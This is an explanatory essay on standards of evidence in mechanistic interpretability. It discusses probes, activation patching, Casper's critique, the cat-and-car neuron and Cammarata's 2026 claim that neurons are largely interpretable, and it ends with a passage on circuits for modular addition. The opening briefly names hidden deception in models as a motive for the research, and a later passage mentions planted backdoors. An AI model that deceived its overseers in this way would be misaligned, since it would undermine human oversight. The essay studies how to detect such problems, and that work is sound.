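# Has pressure for quick, measurable results weakened standards of evidence in AI interpretability?

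## What interpretability claims, and the charge against its evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other recent AI. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network does. To find out why a network gave a certain answer, researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, and others hope to find dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that tests of the network's outputs could miss.

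Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues laid the field's foundations between 2017 and 2020 with studies of image-recognition networks. Most of the work since then has been on language models. Much of the criticism of the field's evidence comes from its own members. Critics, among them the safety researcher Stephen Casper in 2023, say that the field has rewarded high scores, small solved problems and striking demonstrations more than tests of whether its explanations are true. Many also say that standards have slipped because researchers are under pressure to produce results that they can show quickly and measure easily.

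### Neurons, features and circuits

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list in stages called layers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Suppose a neuron receives 3 and 1 and has weights of 2 and −1. The total is 5. A common rule keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 5. That output is an activation, which is a number or list of numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change from one input to the next.

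A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. Components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons rework the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components read. Finally, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means that token is more likely to come next. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive design as central to interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts.

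Most neurons respond to more than one thing, and often those things are unrelated, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that, according to the researchers, the network represents, often as a direction among its activations. With two neurons, a direction might be "neuron 1 up and neuron 2 down by the same amount", and the property is present to the extent that the activations follow that pattern.

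Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features along such directions interfere with each other only slightly, provided few are active at once. The hypothesis is popular but unproved. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Features also lack a satisfactory formal definition, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many authors include Casper and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

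A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. After A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head marks each position with the token just before it. At the second B, a later head attends to the position marked "B", which holds C, and copies C as the prediction.

### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

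Researchers have several tools for finding such things. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. To build one for refusal, a researcher records a model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting one, to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more often.

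Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues that patching is the better choice in most situations, because ablation destroys everything the activation carried. For example, the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" share a language, grammar and type of question, so copying an activation from one to the other changes only what depends on the landmark.

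Suppose a patching experiment uses two prompts. The first is "Ana grew up in Peru, so Ana speaks", which the model should continue with "Spanish". The second replaces Peru with Japan, and the model should continue with "Japanese". The measure is the model's score for "Spanish" minus its score for "Japanese".

| Run | Score for "Spanish" | Score for "Japanese" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru prompt | 6 | 2 | +4 |
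| Japan prompt | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Japan prompt, with head A's activation from the Peru prompt | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The two prompts are 8 points apart, and changing a single attention head, head A, closed 6 of those points. A researcher could report that head A restores 75 per cent of the behaviour, but this result alone wouldn't show that head A is where the model stores Ana's country.

The experiment does not establish that. Suppose the researcher runs the patch in reverse and copies head A's activation from the Japan prompt into the Peru prompt. The difference falls only from +4 to +3. Head A is barely necessary, because a second head, B, carries the same information and either one is nearly enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in real models that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost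 effect. Conversely, if both heads are needed at once, restoring either one alone has no effect, and a researcher who only restores activations will miss both.

The 75 per cent figure also does not show what head A carries. It could be the country, the continent, or the word "Spanish", already computed by an earlier component. Patching detects any difference between the two prompts, and these prompts differ in all three ways. If patching from a third prompt, about Brazil, made the model favour "Portuguese", the head would have to carry more than the continent.

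The measure can mislead. If a patch merely damages the model, so that both answers score 1, the difference is zero, which counts as closing 4 of the 8 points. The researcher then records a 50 per cent recovery, even though the model no longer holds any information about Ana. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this case and advise checking each answer's score separately.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

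Interpretability papers rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest kind is chosen examples, where a researcher collects the inputs that most activate a neuron or feature and names what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that this procedure gives plausible explanations even for directions picked arbitrarily. They cite a study in which people assigned quite different meanings to the same directions inside BERT, a Google language model, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

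Olah and Jermyn defend examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note from Anthropic, by comparing them with Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. Hooke needed no statistics, because the pattern was far too intricate to be an accident or a flaw in the lens, and it would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. This seems right, but an intricate pattern shows only that there is something to explain, and researchers can still be wrong about what it does.

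A probe's accuracy is the standard example of correlational evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case had one thing been different). An accurate refusal probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a certain layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect that the request mentions weapons, and this might affect both the activations that the probe reads and the model's decision. To rule out such alternative explanations, a researcher needs what statisticians call identification assumptions, the conditions under which data or experiments determine a single causal explanation.

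Interventions provide stronger evidence because the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the result, but researchers dispute how much stronger. Heimersheim and Nanda treat patching in one direction as a test of whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, and patching in the other as a test of whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both but hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which an average over many prompts cannot settle. They also caution that a steering direction that reliably produces refusals lets its user influence the behaviour, but may mix several concepts or exploit a route that the model does not normally use. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that part of a measured effect may be unrelated to the variable being tested. It proposes repeating the test with that variable's identity removed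 and everything else matched as closely as possible.

An explanation deserves more trust when it predicts what happens on new inputs, especially inputs unlike the ones it was based on. Many findings fail this test. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail when the data changes. For circuits, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

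Even good predictions mean little without a comparison. A baseline is a simpler method that a new method should beat. A null model is a comparison case, such as an untrained network, in which the claimed structure should be absent. Null models are needed because researchers search so widely. A researcher who examines 10,000 directions, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking meaningful by accident, should expect about 100 meaningless finds. Patching experiments can use similar controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. The other patches the proposed circuit's own heads, but from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. The result supports the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls. Such care is far from universal, and Barez and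 colleagues still list missing baselines among the field's faults, along with cherry-picked examples and poor reproducibility.

Independent replication is the strongest evidence, because another team with its own code and random starting points will not share the first team's lucky choices. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing as reproducible but gives a failing mark to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A team can do part of this checking itself by rerunning its method from different random starting points. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies a checklist to a sample circuit explanation that has good evidence of necessity and sufficiency but no such reruns, and concludes that the circuit could be one of several equally plausible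 ones.

The order is rough because new inputs, baselines and replication are checks that a researcher adds to a correlation or an intervention. Even if ten teams reproduce a correlation, that doesn't show causation.

### The charge in four parts

The quality of interpretability evidence also matters outside the field. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI, a statement that Sharkey and colleagues call false. The charge that pressure has weakened standards combines four claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

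One claim is that pressure for quick, legible results grew. Dated statements by laboratories and funders would support this, as would shorter deadlines and more money tied to demonstrable use. Pressure clearly exists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that "we therefore must move fast" and gave the company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But a single essay cannot show that pressure grew, and the claim would weaken if the field's founders had worked under similar urgency. Pressure to produce numbers may also have little to do with hurry. Olah and Jermyn think summary statistics are popular partly because they are defensible, since scientists from mature fields accept a line plot with error bars as science, whether or not anyone knows what the plotted quantity means.

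Testing the claim that accepted evidence changed requires a comparison across years. A rise in the share of papers supported mainly by a score, along with a fall in the share with hand-built tests, would support the claim, while a flat record would count against it. Surveys of a single period cannot settle the question. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, which they attributed more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. That figure does not show whether an earlier sample would have looked better or worse. A change could also be an improvement, as when a measured effect replaces a handful of pictures.

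It is harder to show that the pressure caused the change. The usual argument relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide to a quality once people target it, because they find ways to raise the number without improving the quality. Interpretability has clear examples. Sparse autoencoders are trained to produce descriptions that use few dictionary items at a time, on the assumption that these are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues report signs that this assumption fails under enough optimisation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has criticised its own metrics for these tools. But a training algorithm that optimises sparsity too far does not show that researchers lowered their standards to get published or to please an employer. Better evidence would be a change that came after the pressure and was largest where the pressure was greatest, or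 researchers' own accounts of tests they skipped for lack of time. The causal claim would be much weaker if academic groups with no product deadlines made the same mistakes at the same rate.

The last claim is that validation suffered. Validation means testing an explanation against an outcome that could show it to be false. Sharkey and colleagues make it the third step of reverse engineering, after taking a network apart and describing the parts, and they say that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. That describes how common the problem is, but the claim is that it got worse. Fewer held-out tests, controls and replications per published claim would support it, and a rise in all of these would undermine it. Counting overturned results is a poor substitute, because a result is overturned only if someone tests it. Many refutations might mean that the original work was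 careless, that checking has improved, or both.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for weak evidence is that the field is young. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability has no established paradigm and that even its basic abstractions are open to debate, so nobody yet knows which quantities deserve careful measurement. When their own team tried a change to its dictionary-learning method, the summary statistics looked promising at first, but the team later examined the features themselves and found that the statistics had been misleading. If the field's youth is the cause, unhurried work should have the same weaknesses, and they should fade as researchers learn what their measures mean. This explanation becomes less convincing if the weaknesses persist after a decade or return after researchers have identified them.

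Another possibility is that the main obstacle to good evidence is the lack of a known right answer to check against. A researcher who proposes a feature has no list of true features to consult, and very different descriptions can fit the same activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two learned descriptions, one with separate entries for speech and music and one whose entries blend them. Without further constraints, both can reproduce the data equally well. Some researchers get round this by compiling a program they wrote into a network's weights, so that they know the answer in advance. If the lack of a right answer is the main obstacle, evidence should be much better in those artificial cases. This lack doesn't excuse skipping tests that need no right answer, such as patching a few random heads.

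Finally, weak standards may predate benchmarks. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2020 when discussing interpretations that failed basic checks. The 2018 study found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an input gave results that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. Barez and colleagues list the main benchmarks for mechanistic methods, which date from 2024 and 2025. If papers from 2018 fail the same checks at the same rate as papers from 2025, benchmark scores cannot have caused the original weakness, although they may have prolonged it.

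## The neuron that responded to cats and cars, 2017 to 2026

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Early interpretability researchers studied it closely, and one of its neurons became their standard example of a neuron that makes no sense on its own, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years they cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that interpretation, which he had helped make famous, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The field had no standard benchmarks when the example first appeared, so the case shows what researchers accepted as evidence before they had scores to compete on.

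### Pictures of what excites a neuron

The example came from feature visualisation, a technique that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The researcher picks a neuron and starts from an image of random noise. For each pixel, a program calculates whether a slightly brighter or darker value would raise the neuron's activation. It then makes all these small changes at once and repeats the process hundreds of times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

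Without constraints, the resulting image looks like television static, because networks respond to fine patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns remain. These constraints make the images readable, but each image then depends partly on the researchers' choices.

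The technique can separate what a neuron responds to from what usually appears alongside it. If the photographs that most excite a neuron all show dogs on grass, a researcher can't tell from them whether it responds to the dog or the grass. A picture generated from scratch should contain only what excites the neuron. A single picture may still miss some of what does, so Olah and colleagues also generated several at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. For one neuron, the batch contained two kinds of animal face and the bodies of cars, and photographs that excited the neuron showed the same things. Olah and colleagues thought such cases suggested that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

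*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) returned to the neuron and called it polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cats and cars might share some visual property because they saw eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets in the visualisations. Their reading became the standard one. AISafety.info's beginners' article *what are polysemantic neurons* repeats that "as far as anyone can tell" the neuron isn't responding to something that cats and cars have in common.

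Whether people can see what a neuron's inputs have in common depends on which concepts they already have. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The researcher sees no connection and calls the direction polysemantic. The visualisations of the cat-and-car neuron couldn't rule out a similar mistake, because people concluded that its inputs had nothing in common after looking at the pictures and seeing no connection.

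### From one neuron to a theory

*Zoom In* also used a car-detecting circuit to introduce superposition. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as a way to use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so a network could store the car signal as a pattern across the dog neurons and recover it later.

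An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a dog produces activations of 9, 0 and 1 in three dog neurons, while a car produces 4, 4 and 4. None of the three detects cars on its own. But a later neuron that adds up the activations and fires only when the total exceeds 11 will fire for the car, at 12, and not for the dog, at 10. Unless something later in the network uses the combination in this way, the moderate responses to cars don't help the network detect them.

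If networks store more features than they have neurons, researchers should expect to find neurons that respond to unrelated things, so the cat-and-car neuron became evidence for this idea, called superposition. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained very small networks that stored more features than they had neurons, provided the features were rarely active together. This showed that superposition is possible, but not that it occurred in InceptionV1. Anthropic (2023) then used the cat-and-car neuron as its first example of why the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and proposed sparse autoencoders as a replacement.

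Researchers soon applied the new tool, sparse autoencoders, to the old network, InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find curve detectors that filled gaps among the known curve-detecting neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. It supported these findings with a variety of examples, which it presented as representative without trying to defend that claim systematically. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity in language models as widespread in *NeuronScope*, and built a team of AI agents to deal with it.

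By then the theory had other support from language models, where researchers had found some neurons that responded to a single thing, such as French text, and others that responded to half a dozen unrelated phrases. A new explanation of one neuron in an image classifier would not invalidate that evidence.

### A test with human subjects

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported a proper early test of whether people could use feature visualisations to predict what a network would do. Each participant studied reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, either generated visualisations or real photographs that strongly excited the unit. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs excited the unit more.

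Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with the visualisations and 92 per cent with the photographs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The photographs were more helpful to experts and lay people alike, whether the researchers had picked the visualisations by hand or at random. The visualisations were therefore informative, but less so than the photographs, a much simpler method that had been available all along.

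The experiment measured only how well people predict responses to ordinary photographs, while feature visualisation is supposed to help people tell whether a neuron responds to, say, the dog in a photograph or the grass. When Casper cited the result in his 2023 critique, a reader pointed out that Olah and colleagues had shown neurons whose most strongly activating photographs looked alike while their visualisations differed. Casper accepted that visualisations can add something to photographs, but still wanted more testing on tasks and less reliance on intuition. The reader's point still leaves the cat-and-car reading unsupported, because nobody had tested whether people can correctly conclude from visualisations that two things have nothing in common.

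### Casper's critique

Casper first criticised the cover images of *Feature Visualization*. They are easy to describe, whereas random visualisations from deep layers of a similar network are murky, as anyone could check in a public gallery. He called polysemanticity a great hypothesis about the cat-and-car neuron, but the selected pictures did not show that the description was complete or correct. He thought the supposed car bonnets looked more like pool tables. He also found it somewhat circular to use photographs to confirm the visualisations, since a researcher could have used the photographs alone.

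Casper had the same worry about circuits. *Zoom In* presented a few combinations of neurons and weights that looked like sensible mechanisms, without correcting for the number of combinations available to search. Casper pointed to an experiment in which researchers got a network to perform a task just by deleting the weights that didn't help. If deletion alone can produce a working subnetwork, finding one that performs a task is weak evidence that the full network works that way. He considered this standard of evidence unacceptable for research that its supporters promote as a way to keep people safe.

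He also criticized the choice of problems. Researchers had explained how networks detect curves, copy repeated sequences, choose a name to complete a sentence, and do addition in which the numbers wrap round as on a clock. The researchers gave little reason for these choices, so readers could not know how many other tasks they had tried and dropped. The answers were also easy to guess, since a person can work out in advance how a curve detector might combine short edges. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program by hand, and he expected dangerous failures to come from those problems. He thought the published explanation of at least one task, sentence completion, covered only a restricted version of the real ability.

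Such work also scaled badly, because experts had to invent each hypothesis themselves. Casper thought researchers who cared about safety should prioritize automating this step over all other mechanistic work. The field had produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He argued that if researchers understood networks, they should be able to debug them, predict which kinds of input would make them fail, and find planted backdoors.

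Casper said that all the papers he criticised made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms, and that the work on curve detectors and on clock addition left little room for plausible doubt. Much the same team studied the curve detectors and the cat-and-car neuron at the same time. For the curve detectors, the researchers drew artificial curves at many angles and measured the responses. They also read the weights to see how the neurons assembled curves from shorter edges, and wrote replacement weights by hand. Any of these tests could have contradicted their account. The claim that cats and cars share nothing got much less scrutiny, although it shaped far more of the field's later research. Neither claim had a benchmark attached to it, so the difference in rigour must have come from something else. Researchers can easily draw curves to test a curve detector, but they can't easily draw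 a feature shared by cats and cars if nobody has thought of it.

Casper's remedy was more measurement, through benchmarks that reward a method for predicting how a network will handle new inputs, for guiding changes to its behaviour, or for replacing it with a simpler system that does the same job. One reason he gave Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, was that if powerful AI might arrive soon, more people should work on practical applications. He also said that benchmarks give clearer signs of progress than exploration does, even if those signs are sometimes muddled, and that people had been making much the same promises for basic research since about 2017.

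In 2023 one of the field's sharpest critics thought its evidence was already weak and wanted benchmarks to strengthen it, which counts against the theory that benchmarks lowered the field's standards. But he also thought that selection could distort research even without a score. If everyone shows their best examples, researchers will favour methods that perform well in the best case over methods that perform well on average. This is a form of Goodhart's law in which the target is a striking picture rather than a number, and it fits the part of the charge that concerns demonstrations.

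### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that the famous examples of polysemanticity in vision models were errors. His new explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarised MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to that shape on other objects, and its response to a cat should fall when someone edits the shape out. Neither needs to happen if the neuron stores two unrelated concepts.

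His objection to the car circuit in *Zoom In* is that no later part of the network uses the combination. In the invented example above, this would mean that no neuron adds up the three dog activations. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second of the right shape. His objection removes the circuit that introduced superposition, but it doesn't refute the idea in general, because the small networks of 2022 are separate evidence for it.

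His main experiment concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. He now blames the network's architecture, the way its layers are arranged and connected, for making the later layers overflow, and he thinks weak tools made the problem look worse. Engineers have since found designs that help deep layers learn better. He reports that with such improvements, and with the same number of neurons and the same training photographs, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer become easily interpretable. Superposition is supposed to arise when a network runs out of neurons, but the improved network has no more than the original, so a shortage can't by itself explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret.

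Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions responded to broader categories, rather than to more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron because they lack space, the smallest versions should have done so the most. His result is better evidence than anything offered for the cat-and-car neuron in 2017 or 2020, because the experiment could easily have had the opposite result.

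Much depends, though, on what "easily interpretable" means. He describes the improved InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. He has published it, so readers can pick neurons at random, which answers Casper's complaint about selected pictures. But they still judge by eye whether a neuron's examples belong together, and the field reached the opposite conclusion about cats and cars the same way.

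The difficulty is greatest for what he calls recursive generalisation, his explanation for most of the polysemanticity that remains. In this account, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to a related thing during training, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is believable, but with enough steps a person can connect almost anything to anything. A fair control would mix examples from two unrelated neurons and measure how often judges still found a chain. The rate might be high, because people readily find meaning in arbitrarily chosen directions.

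His partial answer is that he watched the neurons grow during training. A chain implies an order, such as "diy" appearing before "do it yourself", which a training record can contradict. He also retrained the original design of InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, rather than picking flattering examples. He found them growing into reasonable, adjacent territory, though "reasonable" and "adjacent" are again his judgements.

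### Neurons in language models

The essay extends the argument to language models. In 2023 the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, the figure is roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, considered separately. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. The models, tools and criteria all differ between 2023 and 2026, so the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a measure of progress.

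A fuller study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The study identified three ways in which neurons could have proved hopeless as a basis for interpretation, and tested each.

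A short description can capture what a neuron does only if the neuron's weak activations matter little. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations on each pass through the model, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mostly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

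Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Unlike the pictures of 2017, these descriptions were tested by having a second model use them to make predictions. The second model could tell passages that excite a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but this is an easy test. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a vague description such as "American places" would also score well, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. In a more impressive result, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones that the second model inferred from the description, token by token. Where the neuron fired strongly, the substitutes repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by the removal. The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that excited neurons more than anything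 in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Outsiders began checking within weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) used the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the four model families that do not use a mixture of experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

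| Model family | Parameters (weights), smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure of 92.2 per cent also makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from the roughly 8 per cent implied by the original figure to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent. None of this contradicts the claim that individual neurons have clear jobs, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's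 90 per cent. But the results suggest that understanding each neuron may be easier than explaining how neurons work together, since 286,000 of them combine to produce one token in the largest Gemma model.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what documents Goodfire used and proposes trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn on the spot. Safety researchers mostly want interpretability for unusual situations, so good descriptions of neurons on ordinary text would not answer their main question.

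Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

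Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to what Casper had asked for because it compares neurons with other tools on practical tasks. They found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons work about as well as trained methods.

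### The reception, and what a company essay can establish

Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

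Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This narrows the gap with Hilton considerably. A researcher could know the main function of 90 per cent of neurons and still understand only a tiny fraction of what a model computes with them. Potts's "hunch" seems too harsh for the vision experiments, which involved retraining networks and could have failed. It more fairly describes the language-model figures as they stood in October, before the companion study. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position on the theory itself, expecting superposition in the running total that a language model's components read from and add to, but not in its neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much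 interference.

Goodfire published the essay on its own website as an informal working hypothesis. The format doesn't prove the argument weak, and it let Cammarata explain at length why he had changed his mind and admit that he had been wrong, which is rare in research papers. But it also meant that the conclusion became public almost four weeks before the detailed study of language models. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the claim that networks are legible. OpenAI has discussed acquiring the company or forming a partnership with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks. Goodfire's interest is a reason to want checks from people with nothing to gain, though it is little evidence about whether the neurons are clean. Shone and Dunlap's work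 helps because it came from a different company, Anthropic, which had done much to lead the field away from neurons.

The essay contains one direct piece of evidence about pressure for numbers. In a footnote to the 90 per cent figure, Cammarata explains that the result depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. He doesn't think a single score is important and had taken it out, but he put one back because early reviewers felt "unanchored without even a rough number". This pressure came from readers of a draft, not from a funder or a deadline. On 16 October the Chinese technology site Leiphone announced in the headline of 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that AI is not a black box and that 99 per cent of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata had given that figure for one layer of a small image classifier.

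## Small networks that do arithmetic: rival explanations of one mechanism

Some researchers train tiny networks on exact tasks, such as adding two numbers, because they can run such a network on every possible input. A claim about a neuron in an image classifier, by contrast, always rests on a sample of possible photographs. The researchers also already understand the mathematics of the task. Training takes little compute, so another team can make a hundred copies of the network and check a claim on all of them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses a network so simple that a formula gives the weights that solve the task.

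Findings from such networks may not apply to larger ones. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) wrote that if different networks learn similar mechanisms for similar tasks, lessons from small networks should carry over to the models people use. If they don't, researchers would do better to build automated tools for the large models themselves. Their paper then became one side of a dispute about how a very small network worked.

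### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 8 plus 6 is 2, because the total wraps round after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do the same with the numbers 0 to 112. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

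Nanda and colleagues read the weights and concluded that the network places the numbers round a circle and adds their angles. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two angles x and y with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which puts it at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

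With one circle, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 0.87, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network gets round this by using several circles with different spacings and adding up the scores. Suppose a second clock puts consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart:

| Candidate answer to 8 + 6 | Score, 30-degree spacing | Score, 150-degree spacing | Total |
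|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer is now a full point behind. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles.

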